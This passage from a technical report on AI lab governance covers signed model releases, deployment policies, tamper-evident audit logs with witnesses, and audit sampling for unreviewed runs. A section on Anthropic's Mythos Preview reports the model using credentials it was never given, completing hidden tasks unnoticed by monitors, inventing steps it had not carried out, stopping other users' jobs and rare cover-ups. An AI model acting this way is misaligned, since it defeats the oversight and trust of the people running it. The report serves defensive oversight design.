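| Release decision | Two reviewers | Who may use the model, in which services and until when |

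The release decision serves the same purpose for a deployment as the approval record does for a training run. Because each statement is a separate file, reviewers can add the decision weeks after the training system signs the model, but someone could also delete an unfavourable test result without breaking any signature. ralphbean asks whether the model signature should include hashes of the other statements. This would expose a deletion, but the lab would have to sign the model again after every new test. It is simpler to require results from a fixed list of tests.

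These formats don't specify what a safety review has to contain. OMS doesn't yet have fields for compliance information, although Maruseac and colleagues are working on them, so a lab would probably have to design its own predicate for the release decision.

### The policy that the serving system applies

The serving system compares the statements with a policy. A short one might look like this:

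```
to load model M for service S:
    require M's folder contains exactly the files in the manifest,
            and every hash matches
    require a manifest signature from the training system
    require signed results for this manifest from every test S needs
    require a decision for this manifest, signed by two reviewers
            from outside M's team
    require S is a service that the decision allows
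    require the decision is still in date and nobody has withdrawn it
    if any check fails: refuse, log the attempt, alert the reviewers
```

If an engineer tries to serve checkpoint 43, the policy blocks it because there are no test results for its manifest. If the tests are complete but the reviewers haven't decided yet, the fourth check fails. Trying to use M7-RL in a customer service tool fails the fifth check, because the reviewers approved it only for the coding assistant.

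The word "exactly" in the first check matters because, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing software can be set to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. With that setting on, someone could put a 200-megabyte adapter next to M7-RL's weights and the check would still pass.

Kubernetes can enforce much of such a policy through its admission controls, as is already common for container images, the packaged software that servers run. Kubernetes (2023) describes a controller that checks an image's signature when someone creates a pod, a group of containers that run together. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start and Kubernetes never downloads the image. In an example from SUSE's documentation, the engineer gets an error ending "no signatures found for image".

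Weights usually sit in separate storage, so a check on the container image doesn't cover them. According to the abstract of a June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, container images get signed and verified, but AI models "almost never do". Tools for closing this gap are fairly new. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces software that looks for certain labels in the cluster and verifies the models they refer to before use. The developer font describes a prototype in *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models* in which Kubernetes adds a small container to the pod to check the model first, and the pod fails to start if the model doesn't pass.

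If a label triggers the check, an engineer can presumably avoid it by leaving the label off. The DevConf.CZ talk therefore adds a second tool, Kyverno, to block any workload that refers to an unsigned model. The lab would still have to write its own rules about tests and release decisions and install everything on every cluster.

### How Google checks its own software

Google has used a deployment check of this kind in production for years. Google (2019) announced it publicly, and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how it worked as of May 2024. Borg is the system that runs Google's software across its data centres. The check works like this:

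1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews the code.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of its sources and hashes.
3. The owners of each service write a policy on what may run under that service's identity. Changing the policy also takes a review.
4. When someone submits a job, Borg's controller checks it against the policy. If the job passes, the controller issues the certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services. Otherwise the job doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it is normally allowed to run jobs.

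An AI lab could usefully copy the practice of tying signature policy to the identity a model runs under. M7-RL could then run unreviewed in a testing sandbox under one identity, but it couldn't run under the coding assistant's identity, so it couldn't reach the assistant's users or data.

Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but they have to write a justification. The system logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the identity. For ordinary violations that turn up after launch, the system notifies only the service's owners. That would be too weak for a lab, because the owners may be the people who skipped the review.

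Google also allows exceptions. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies or turn the check off entirely, and other services can opt out of blocking in rare cases if they justify it. Google doesn't always require human review before deployment when engineers are iterating on machine learning code, and relies on other controls that it doesn't describe. At an AI lab, that exception could cover much of the work. Google's example shows that a very large company can run such a system. It doesn't show how much the check catches, because Google gives no figures for how often it blocks a job or how often engineers override it.

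Google Cloud sells a version of this check to customers. Each step in a customer's release process produces a signed attestation, and the system blocks any image that lacks a required attestation. A lab could make its safety review one of these steps.

### Changes after start-up

The model or its approval can change after the check, and a server may run for weeks. In font's prototype, one container verifies the files and another then loads them, so someone who can write to the storage could swap a file in between. Some serving software can load an adapter, or a whole new set of weights, while it is running. Reviewers may also withdraw their approval.

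If a lab's servers restart every three weeks and an engineer loads an adapter into one of them on the second day, a start-up check misses it for 19 days, and never detects it if the engineer removes the adapter before the restart. The lab should therefore apply the policy every time the server loads something, and repeat the check on a schedule. Google rechecks running jobs against their current policies at least once a day. Hashing 2 terabytes with 64 workers takes less than 35 seconds, so a lab could do it far more often.

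The scheduled check has to cover the weights in the server's memory, since these can change while the files on disk stay the same. But if someone has altered the server's software, it can return the hash of the original weights. To rule this out, the lab needs evidence that doesn't come from that software.

### Apple's stronger design

In 2024, Apple built a service on this principle to handle iPhone requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple designed it for privacy, but the mechanism would also suit a lab. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records a hash of all the code in each production release in a public, tamper-evident log. The phone compares each server's attestation with the log and encrypts its request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

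The phone does the checking, so Apple's staff can't exempt a server from it. They also can't easily change a server after it starts, because it has no remote shell (a way to log in and type commands), can't load new code while running, and protects the model's files against changes in the same way as the operating system.

A lab could set up the assistant on each employee's laptop to send prompts only to servers whose attested software and model are in a log of approved deployments. An engineer could still start an unreviewed server, but the standard assistant wouldn't connect to it. The engineer would have to give colleagues a different program to reach it, and the lab could look for such programs on its network.

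Apple publishes its software images within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if updates come out first. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can then download the software, check the log's consistency and run a release on a Mac. Outsiders could therefore see that a new release exists well before they can inspect it. The log also shows only what Apple runs, so Apple could log a model that nobody had tested for safety, and phones would accept it.

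The first version of Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips, which AI labs don't use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that the design would also run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware there and, for the most sensitive components, relies on security chips from at least two independent vendors. Apple was still phasing in the full protections that summer. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders can't rebuild the software from its published source and confirm that the result matches what runs on the servers. The objection is fair for anyone relying on the source code, though researchers can examine the published programs directly. A lab checking its own systems has the source code and could set up its builds so that a second team can reproduce them.

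The design would be hard to use on a research cluster, where engineers constantly log in to machines and change code. It seems more realistic for a service with many users, such as an internal assistant. Chips could eventually enforce similar rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their proposed tamper-proof hardware could let a model run only on approved devices with the intended safeguards in place.

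### What else makes up a deployment

M7-RL's behaviour in the coding assistant depends on much more than its weights:

| Component | Example of a change | What goes unreviewed if the lab signs only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Someone adds one trained on software exploits | New abilities, or refusals that no longer work |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A rule to ask before deleting files disappears | More reckless behaviour |
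| Safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) | A setting turns them off for one team | Dangerous answers that reviewers expected the classifiers to block |
| Tools | The model gets internet access and a password for the code repository | Actions that were impossible during testing |
| User group | Access grows from 40 testers to the whole company | Uses that nobody tested, and far more of them |

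The setting that switched off Anthropic's biology filters for some contractors is an example of the third row. A signature check on the weights would have passed every day, because the weights had not been changed.

The lab can cover these components with a second manifest, which lists the hash of the model's manifest, each adapter, the system prompt, the classifiers and their settings, and the permitted tools. Reviewers then sign a decision about this deployment manifest, and the policy needs one more line:

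```
    require hash(weights, adapters, prompt, classifiers, tools, users)
            == the deployment hash in the decision
```

Some of the software for these checks exists. Kubernetes can store settings such as prompts in a ConfigMap object. In Sigstore's *Example k8s admission controller for k8s manifest verification*, the cluster rejects an unsigned ConfigMap and, later, an unsigned edit to a signed one.

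Prompts may change several times a week, and a full review each time would be impractical. Reviewers can instead sign limits on what may change, rather than a single version. For M7-RL, they might let a colleague approve changes to the prompt's wording but require a new decision for any added tool or change to the classifiers. The prompt may also include the date or the user's documents, so the lab has to hash only the template, without the parts that vary.

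Tools are harder to verify. The service behind a tool can gain new functions while its name stays the same, and an employee can run the model in a coding program on their own machine, with all their own permissions. The server can't check any of this. A model may also gain access that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in tests and internal use, early versions of the model found passwords for messaging services and source code by reading the memory of other programs. A signed list of the model's tools would have been accurate but would not have shown this access.

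Because the user group isn't a file, the lab has to get its current members from the system that controls employees' accounts and compare them with the decision whenever the group changes.

### Separate sign-offs for each stage

One set of weights can need several release decisions. M7-RL might be approved for 40 testers in March, all staff in April and customers in June, with different tools, safeguards and expiry dates each time. If the lab records only that M7-RL is "approved", the March decision could be used to serve it to customers. The lab also needs a separate entry for each variant, so that approval of the normal version can't be used to deploy a helpful-only version in the staff assistant.

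A sign-off for internal use can include an alignment review. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, the first it had required before wide internal use of a model. It had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic added the review because Mythos Preview seemed likely to be much more capable than earlier models, and its main worry was that the model might damage the company's own systems.

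During the 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools that would let it act on its own, such as the coding agent Claude Code. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, tried to get it to steal its own weights, and replayed a week of requests from the company's coding agents. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block, and the model became available internally on 24 February 2026.

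The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it hadn't carried out. Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model published internal technical material on a public web page. In another, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user.

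Anthropic gives several reasons for the misses. Its automated testing system could not easily simulate the very long sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. Only a few people had access, so they tried a narrower range of situations, and the short testing period led everyone to look for blatant failures. The company also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an earlier version of the model.

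Rare behaviour is a problem for any short review. If something happens in a fraction *p* of sessions, the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is approximately:

*n ≈ 3 ÷ p*

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so testers using ordinary sampling would need at least 3 million transcripts to be likely to find one. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts for its entire alignment assessment, which took far longer than a day. Testers need fewer transcripts when they design tests to provoke a behaviour, but they have to think of that behaviour first. Anthropic has since added tests that continue real sessions in which earlier models misbehaved.

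The sign-off was still worth having, and Anthropic plans to repeat it for future models. A lab could make such an approval expire after a week and renew it only once reviewers have read the monitoring reports. Later versions also need their own approval. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents, and each change produced different weights from those in the 24-hour review. The signature policy would block every new version until someone signed for it. A small update might get a shorter check, but someone would have to decide that it was small.

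In a separate decision about outside release, Anthropic announced in April that it would give Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. It urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. A signature check can verify what runs on Anthropic's own servers, but not what a partner has connected the model to.

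## Audit logs that reveal later tampering

Launch checks, key services and serving systems all write to logs, and those logs are the first place to look for a skipped review. But an ordinary log is a file or database table that an administrator can edit. Suppose an engineer uses an emergency override to fine-tune the hypothetical model M7 without a review, and an administrator later deletes the entry. The log then looks as if nobody had used the override.

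A lab can limit who can edit its audit log, but someone has to administer it, and that person may report to the manager who skipped the review. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect an edit even if the administrator who made it controls the whole system.

### Linking each entry to the one before

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to stop people from backdating documents. In one of their schemes, a client sends a time-stamping service the hash of a document, so the service never sees the document itself. The service returns a signed, numbered certificate that contains the time, the client's number, the hash and a link to the previous certificate. A log can use a simpler version of the link:

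*link(n) = hash(entry n, link(n − 1))*

If someone changes entry 5, link 5 changes, and so does every link after it. Anyone who kept a copy of link 8 can recalculate it from the entries and will get a different value.

The copy must be kept where the administrator can't change it. Recalculating a million links takes a computer about a second, so an administrator who controls every copy can edit entry 5 and rebuild the rest. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. Haber and Stornetta recognised that someone could still forge a chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Because other clients held certificates from the same chain, a challenger could ask the next client for theirs, then the one after that. Surety, a company that has used their ideas since 1995, has also printed the current hash in the New York Times, according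 to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

Checking a chain is slow, however. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million, the lab has to supply the hash of every later entry, which is half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

### A tree of eight entries

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. Researchers had long used such trees for fixed sets of data, and Crosby and Wallach showed how to use one for a log that keeps growing.

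Here are eight entries from an invented log. The real hashes would be 32 bytes long, so the example uses two-digit numbers instead:

| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers approve the run M7-RL | 41 |
| 2 | The scheduler launches its first job | 19 |
| 3 | The job loads M7's weights | 62 |
| 4 | The scheduler refuses a job that has no approval | 35 |
| 5 | An engineer uses an emergency override | 93 |
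| 6 | The engineer's job loads M7's weights | 25 |
| 7 | An administrator changes the launch policy | 77 |
| 8 | Reviewers approve M7-RL for the coding assistant | 71 |

To combine two hashes, the example multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Entries 1 and 2 give 3 × 41 + 7 × 19 = 256, so their combined hash is 56. The whole tree looks like this:

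```
                      61
            85                  58
       56        31        54        28
     41  19    62  35    93  25    77  71
      1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
```

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that entry 5 is there, the lab supplies the entry and the hashes 25, 28 and 85. An auditor who already has the root, 61, does the following:

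1. Hash entry 5, which gives 93.
2. Combine 93 and 25. The sum is 454, so the result is 54.
3. Combine 54 and 28. The sum is 358, so the result is 58.
4. Combine 85 and 58. The sum is 661, so the result is 61, which matches the root.

A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the log between two versions. Suppose the lab published the root 33 when the log had six entries. It now publishes 61 as the root for eight entries and supplies the hashes 54, 28 and 85. The auditor combines 85 and 54 to get the old root, 33. Then the auditor combines 54 and 28 to get 58, and 85 and 58 to get the new root, 61. Both roots are computed from the same 85 and 54, which together cover entries 1 to 6, so those entries haven't changed.

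Suppose that, before publishing the second root, the administrator replaces the override in entry 5 with a harmless event whose hash is 14. The hash for entries 5 and 6 becomes 17 instead of 54, and the new root becomes 84. No honest consistency proof connects 33 to 84. If the administrator supplies 17, the old root comes out as 74 instead of 33, and if they supply 54, the new root comes out as 61 instead of 84. Someone could find a false proof by trial and error with two-digit numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with 32-byte hashes, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

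### Proof sizes for a million entries

An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A tree with 20 levels below the root can hold 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, so the proof for a log of a million entries is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof contains at most one more hash. Each time the log doubles in size, the proofs grow by 32 bytes.

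In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a random event was present, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. A lab that logged 10 million events a week would average only 17 a second, and a proof that an event was in a year's log would contain 29 hashes.

### What the proofs do and don't establish

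The best-known log of this kind covers website certificates, the digital documents browsers use to check that a site is genuine. If a company issues one to the wrong person, an attacker can impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed public logs of all certificates so that site owners could spot any they hadn't requested. Each log regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the log's signature.

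An inclusion proof against a signed tree head shows that the log contains an entry with exactly the given content at a stated position. A consistency proof between two tree heads shows that every entry under the earlier head is still there under the later one, unaltered and in the same order.

Neither proof shows that an entry was true when it was written. If reviewers sign an approval without reading the test results, the log will still preserve the approval. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for private logs, specifies that producers must not present such proofs as evidence that a log's contents are accurate.

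The proofs also don't show that the log includes every event. If a fine-tuning job never goes through the launch check, it isn't logged, and all the proofs still verify. They can't rule out that the lab keeps another log elsewhere, either.

Published heads establish the time of an entry only approximately. If a lab publishes a head every hour, an unapproved job could start at 14:05, and an administrator could add an approval at 14:40 and place it before the launch in the log. The head published at 15:00 would make that false order permanent. Mih puts the backdating window at the interval between heads plus the time an outside party takes to confirm one. A lab could shorten this window by publishing a head every minute.

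It is also much easier to show that the log contains an approval for a run than that it doesn't, because ruling one out means reading every entry. Google calls this a "full audit" and expects a few dedicated auditors to do it. A lab can avoid this search by requiring each team to produce an inclusion proof for its approval and treating any run without one as unreviewed.

### When two readers see different histories

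Suppose the lab creates a split view by keeping one version of the log for the security team and another for the board. The security team's version contains the override, while the board's has a harmless event in its place. Each version has its own signed heads, and every proof within each version is valid.

Laurie and colleagues solve this by having readers compare heads with each other. If two signed heads have the same number of entries but different roots, the signatures prove that the operator cheated. This works only if the readers are in contact, and a board member and an outside auditor may never think to compare two 32-byte numbers.

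Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that confirms that each new head extends the last one it saw. According to the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, it works like this:

1. The log sends the witness a new head, the size of the log when the witness last signed a head, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the size with its own record.
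3. It checks the consistency proof.
4. If everything matches, it saves the new head and returns a dated signature, called a cosignature.

If a witness has cosigned the six-entry head with root 33, it will refuse to cosign any later head from the version without the override. The witness needs to store only the latest head for each log, so running one takes very little work. It never sees the entries, so an auditor, a government body or a rival company could be the witness without learning what the lab is working on.

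One cosignature doesn't rule out a split view, though. As Sigsum (2022), a project that builds transparency logs, explains, it means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting head. A witness's first cosignature says even less, because it has nothing earlier to compare. Readers should therefore require cosignatures from several witnesses. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *q* cosignatures, then for two conflicting heads to pass:

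*witnesses that must sign both ≥ 2q − n*

With five witnesses and four required cosignatures, the lab could get two conflicting histories accepted only if at least three witnesses cheated. If readers required only two cosignatures, the lab could show one history to two witnesses and another to two others, and no witness would have to cheat. The witnesses also need to be independent of the lab. Mih treats a witness run by the log's operator as just another copy of the log.

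Haber and Stornetta proposed a similar scheme in 1991, in which a document's own hash determines which clients have to sign it, so a forger can't choose signers who will collude. Even if 90% of clients were corrupt, a forger who needed 300 signatures would have to try about 50 trillion documents to find one whose hash selected only corrupt clients. A lab won't have thousands of possible witnesses, so it should name a few and ask all of them to sign.

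Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a subtler attack, in which the lab keeps showing an auditor an old head that the witnesses did sign, while its servers accept newer entries that the auditor never sees. The log and the witnesses have signed nothing false, so there is no misconduct to prove. Dates on cosignatures help because a witness that has moved on to a newer head won't sign the old one again, and the auditor can reject any head that is too old. But a lab could keep some witnesses on the old head and have others sign the newer heads for its servers. The witness protocol leaves this problem unsolved and suggests that auditors may need more cosignatures than other readers. Mih's draft has operators declare a maximum interval between heads, so that a missing head is a warning.

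These logs reveal tampering only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows no one will ever audit a particular head can tamper freely with the entries that head covers. Auditors don't have to check every head, but each one should have some chance of being checked.

### Which events a lab should log

As with the model registry, the software that performs an action should write the entry. A useful minimum would be:

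| Event | What the entry contains | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Job, run identifier, chips and hash of the approval record | Hardware sensors and the compute ledger |
| Refusal | Job, requester and the check that failed | Later jobs by the same person |
| Override | Who used it, why, and when it expires | The review that should follow |
| Weight read | Model hash, machine and declared use | The model's status in the registry |
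| Approval or withdrawal | Hash of the signed record, and the approvers | Every job or service that relies on it |
| Policy change | Hashes of the old and new policy, and who approved the change | Jobs that started under the new policy |

The log should include refusals, which are easy to leave out because nothing ran. If the scheduler refuses a fine-tuning job on 2,000 chips at 10:00 and the same engineer launches an "evaluation" on 2,000 chips at 10:20, a reviewer should look at the second job. The log should also include policy changes, because an administrator could turn off the launch check for ten minutes, start a job and turn the check back on. The policy would look correct before and after, so only the log would show that the check had been off.

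The log should also show when logging stops, as happened with Anthropic's biology filters. If every system writes a short "still running" entry each minute, a gap is immediately visible.

The lab can go further and make logging compulsory for approvals. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to reject certificates that didn't appear in a log, which would force companies to log them. The programming language Go uses the same approach for software packages. According to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), Go's public log is the source of truth for package hashes, so an attacker who releases a malicious version can't hide the entry. A lab's scheduler could likewise accept an approval only if it comes with an inclusion proof under a head that the witnesses have signed. An administrator then couldn't add an approval after the launch or use a secret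 one. Certificate logs allow a delay between accepting an entry and adding it, so a bad certificate can be in use before anyone can find it. A lab can avoid this problem because a training job can usually wait a minute for the next head.

A log does not alert anyone to problems on its own. Laurie and colleagues relied on site owners to look for bad certificates. A lab needs software that reads every new entry and compares it with the others, and staff who respond to what the software finds.

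### Publishing proof without the contents

Lab logs contain secrets, such as model names, the size of training runs and who works on what. The lab can keep the records private and put only their hashes in the tree. The published heads then reveal only how many entries there are and how often the lab publishes. Mih suggests that operators who consider even the number of entries sensitive could add dummy ones.

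An ordinary hash isn't enough to hide a short record, because someone can guess the contents. Suppose an entry states which of 3,000 accounts loaded which of 50 models, and at what second of the day. That gives about 13 billion possibilities, and a graphics chip can hash them all in seconds and find the match. This matters even if the lab never publishes the tree, because inclusion proofs reveal neighbouring hashes. In the example, the proof for entry 5 includes 25, the hash of entry 6. To prevent guessing, the lab adds a long random number to each record before hashing it:

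*commitment = hash(random number, record)*

The result is called a commitment because the lab can't later change the record without changing the hash. Nobody can work out the record from the hash. Suppose the lab approves M7-RL in March and an outside auditor asks about it in September. The lab hands over the approval record, its random number and about 20 hashes, and the auditor checks them against a head that the witnesses signed in March. The auditor learns that the approval existed by March, but nothing about the lab's other projects.

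The lab can delete a record it no longer needs, because the commitment stays in the tree. But someone who wants to hide an override could also delete the record and its random number, leaving the auditor an entry that nobody can open. The lab therefore needs a rule on how long to keep each kind of record.

Crosby and Wallach devised a way to prove that a list of events is complete. The logging software flags each override and every hash above it in the tree. It includes the flags in what it hashes, so nobody can remove one later without changing the hashes. To show that entry 5 is the only override in the example, the lab supplies the same three hashes as before, 85, 25 and 28. These cover the other seven entries and have no flags, so none of those entries is an override. The proof relies on the software having set the flags correctly.

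The method works with numbers as well as flags. If each job's entry includes its chip-hours and every hash also records the sum of the chip-hours below it, the root includes the total for the whole log. The lab could compare this total with the compute ledger.

### Software that a lab could use

Trillian is Google's general-purpose software for tamper-evident logs, and logs for website certificates, Go packages and Sigstore signatures have all run on it. Its developers now only maintain it, and the *Trillian* documentation directs new users to its successor, Tessera. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists AI model transparency as another use for tamper-evident logs.

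Tessera is a library that a lab can build into its approval system. It runs on Google's or Amazon's cloud, or on the lab's own machines. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports speeds of more than 10,000 entries a second on ordinary file storage and 5,000 on Google's cloud. These are the developers' own figures, but a lab needs only a small fraction of that speed. Tessera also supports witnesses, which can be public or private.

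Rekor is the log in which Sigstore records signatures. Its second version is built on Tessera, formerly called Trillian-Tessera, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* says that built-in witnessing strengthens the guarantee that the log only grows. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, it starts a new log each year and archives the old one as static files. That makes it cheaper to run, but anyone looking for an approval from two years ago has to search that year's log. Sigstore says organisations can also run Rekor without the rest of the signing system.

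Some labs already have a more limited protection in their cloud accounts. CloudTrail, which records activity in Amazon's cloud, can produce a digest file every hour. As AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains, each digest contains the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest, so the digests form a chain like Haber and Stornetta's. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the feature is on by default for new trails created in the console. A lab can run a command that detects whether log files or digests have been changed or deleted. AWS notes that the command checks only log files that a digest refers to. If an administrator turns the trail off for an hour, there is no log from that hour to check.

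| System | How it links entries | Who can catch a rewritten history | Where it fits in a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessera | Merkle tree | Anyone with an earlier head, and witnesses | A new log of approvals, launches and overrides |
| Rekor v2 | Merkle tree, with a new log each year | Anyone with an earlier head, and witnesses | Signatures on models and approvals |
| CloudTrail | Chain of hourly digests | Anyone who runs the validation command | Activity in the lab's Amazon accounts |
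| Mih's CLL | A form of Merkle tree | Witnesses, if the operator uses them | Private records that only the lab can read |

CloudTrail suits a lab that trusts Amazon but not its own administrators. It doesn't cover jobs on the lab's own clusters or decisions reviewers make outside the cloud account.

Mih's design comes closest to what an AI lab needs because the records stay private and only the heads leave the company. It is also meant for records of AI agents' actions, which can run to thousands a day. But it is one person's draft from August 2026, which the standards body hasn't adopted, and it specifies a format rather than software a lab could install.

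For AI, most recent work covers only part of the problem. Atlas, the Intel prototype, logs how a model was made, and Apple logs its server software. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal audit team could examine logging, access controls, release decisions and overrides. They expect the findings to stay valid longer than model test results, because logging systems change more slowly than models. They don't propose a particular kind of log, and an audit team using an ordinary one would have to trust the administrators it was auditing not to have altered it.

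## What outside auditors can check

Log proofs can't reveal a run that nobody logged, and an outside auditor who works only from the lab's own files can't find a run those files omit. Financial auditors deal with this problem by testing in two directions. They trace some deliveries into a firm's accounts to find sales the firm left out, and trace some entries back to deliveries to find sales it made up.

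### Sampling in both directions

For an AI lab, the first test starts from signs of activity and looks for an approval:

1. The auditor gets a record of activity from someone who doesn't run the training, ideally from outside the company.
2. They draw a random sample from it.
3. For each item, the lab has to name the run or deployment responsible and produce its approval record.
4. The auditor checks the record's signatures, dates and limits, and reports any item without a valid approval.

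| Source | What the auditor draws | What the lab has to produce | What the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | One chip and one random hour | The job on that chip at that hour, and its approval | Undeclared work on the lab's own clusters |
| Cloud invoices | A charge for rented chips | The jobs that the charge paid for, and their approvals | Training outside the monitored clusters |
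| Power bills | One month at one site | Declared jobs that account for the electricity | Chips missing from the records |
| Public releases | A model that customers can use | The release decision for the weights now in service | A model or update that skipped review |

The auditor should get invoices and bills directly from the cloud company, the utility and the chip supplier, because the lab could leave some out. A power bill can't identify a run, so the auditor has to compare it with all the declared work, as in whole-cluster accounting. The other three sources lead to a particular job or model.

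The second test starts from the approval records and looks for the matching runs. It can reveal a run that went over its compute ceiling or an approval signed after the launch, but not a run that has no approval. Suppose a lab carried out 1,000 runs and approved 980 of them. An auditor could examine all 980 approvals and learn nothing about the other 20. In the first test, each of the 20 has the same chance of selection as any other run.

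That holds only if the list of activity is complete. If someone deletes the 20 runs from the lab's scheduler before the lab exports the list, the first test fails too.

### How large a sample to draw

If a fraction *p* of runs lack approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs misses all of them is approximately:

*chance of missing them all ≈ (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 2% of runs are unapproved, an auditor who samples 50 runs at random will miss all the unapproved ones about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). For a sample of 150, the same formula gives 5%. If there are 1,000 runs in total, the true figure is about 4%, because the formula assumes the auditor could draw the same run twice.

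A lab may have unapproved runs even if an auditor's random sample contains none. If an auditor checks 150 of 1,000 runs at random and finds an approval for every one, up to 18 of the 1,000 could still be unapproved at the usual 95% confidence level. If only one is unapproved, the sample has an 85% chance of missing it. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching a lab that habitually skips reviews than at finding a single unapproved run.

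Drawing a chip and an hour at random helps detect large runs, because runs that use more compute are more likely to be drawn. In the earlier example of a 20,000-chip cluster, a 30-day month contains 14.4 million chip-hours. Fifty draws would miss an undeclared run of 1.2 million chip-hours only about 1% of the time. But 150 draws would miss a fine-tuning job that used 1% of the compute of M7's pretraining, or about 48,000 chip-hours, 61% of the time. To detect small jobs, the auditor would do better to sample separately from jobs that load a frontier model's weights.

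A dishonest lab could claim that a chip used for an unreviewed run was working on an approved one. Auditors should therefore check that the chip-hours attributed to each approved run match that run's recorded total.

### Internal and external audit

A lab's own staff could also carry out these tests. An internal audit team reports to the board and is separate from the teams it examines. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff one: with employees, with an outside firm, or with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about how the lab works and needs wider access to secrets. Gomez and colleagues think the third option is the most flexible.

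They also list evidence that auditors would need for "reasonable assurance", the standard for a full audit. Some internal audit standards also allow "limited assurance", which rests on less evidence. Several of the tests would help find skipped reviews:

| Evidence | Example test |
|---|---|
| The lab's safety framework | Find recorded cases in which it stopped or changed a decision |
| Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee | Check whether a deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
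| Saved checkpoints | Check that the deployed weights match the version that was tested for safety |
| Change logs for training code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |

The first test is useful because a framework that has never stopped anything may not be working. But none of the example tests starts from chips, power or invoices, so they would mostly find problems in work the lab had already recorded. An internal team could easily add the sampling test. The result would be more credible if an outsider picked the items at random and watched staff retrieve the records.

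### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for external audits, ranging from one where auditors largely take the company's word to one where they assume it might be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Can it find undisclosed training runs? |
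|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | No |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | No |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Major ones, if the compute accounting is adequate |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, including fairly small ones |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. So the audits they consider practical today would miss a training run that the lab didn't disclose.

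Some unreviewed runs are launched openly, though. At AAL-2, auditors see records of compute allocation and decisions, and they interview staff, so they could notice that nobody reviewed such a run if it fell within their sample.

Sampling invoices and chip inventories seems cheap enough to add to an AAL-2 audit. It wouldn't expose a determined cover-up, but it could catch a rented cluster that someone forgot to declare. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards against omission, including compute accounting, whistleblower rewards and random samples of logs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

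### Trading access for data and compute

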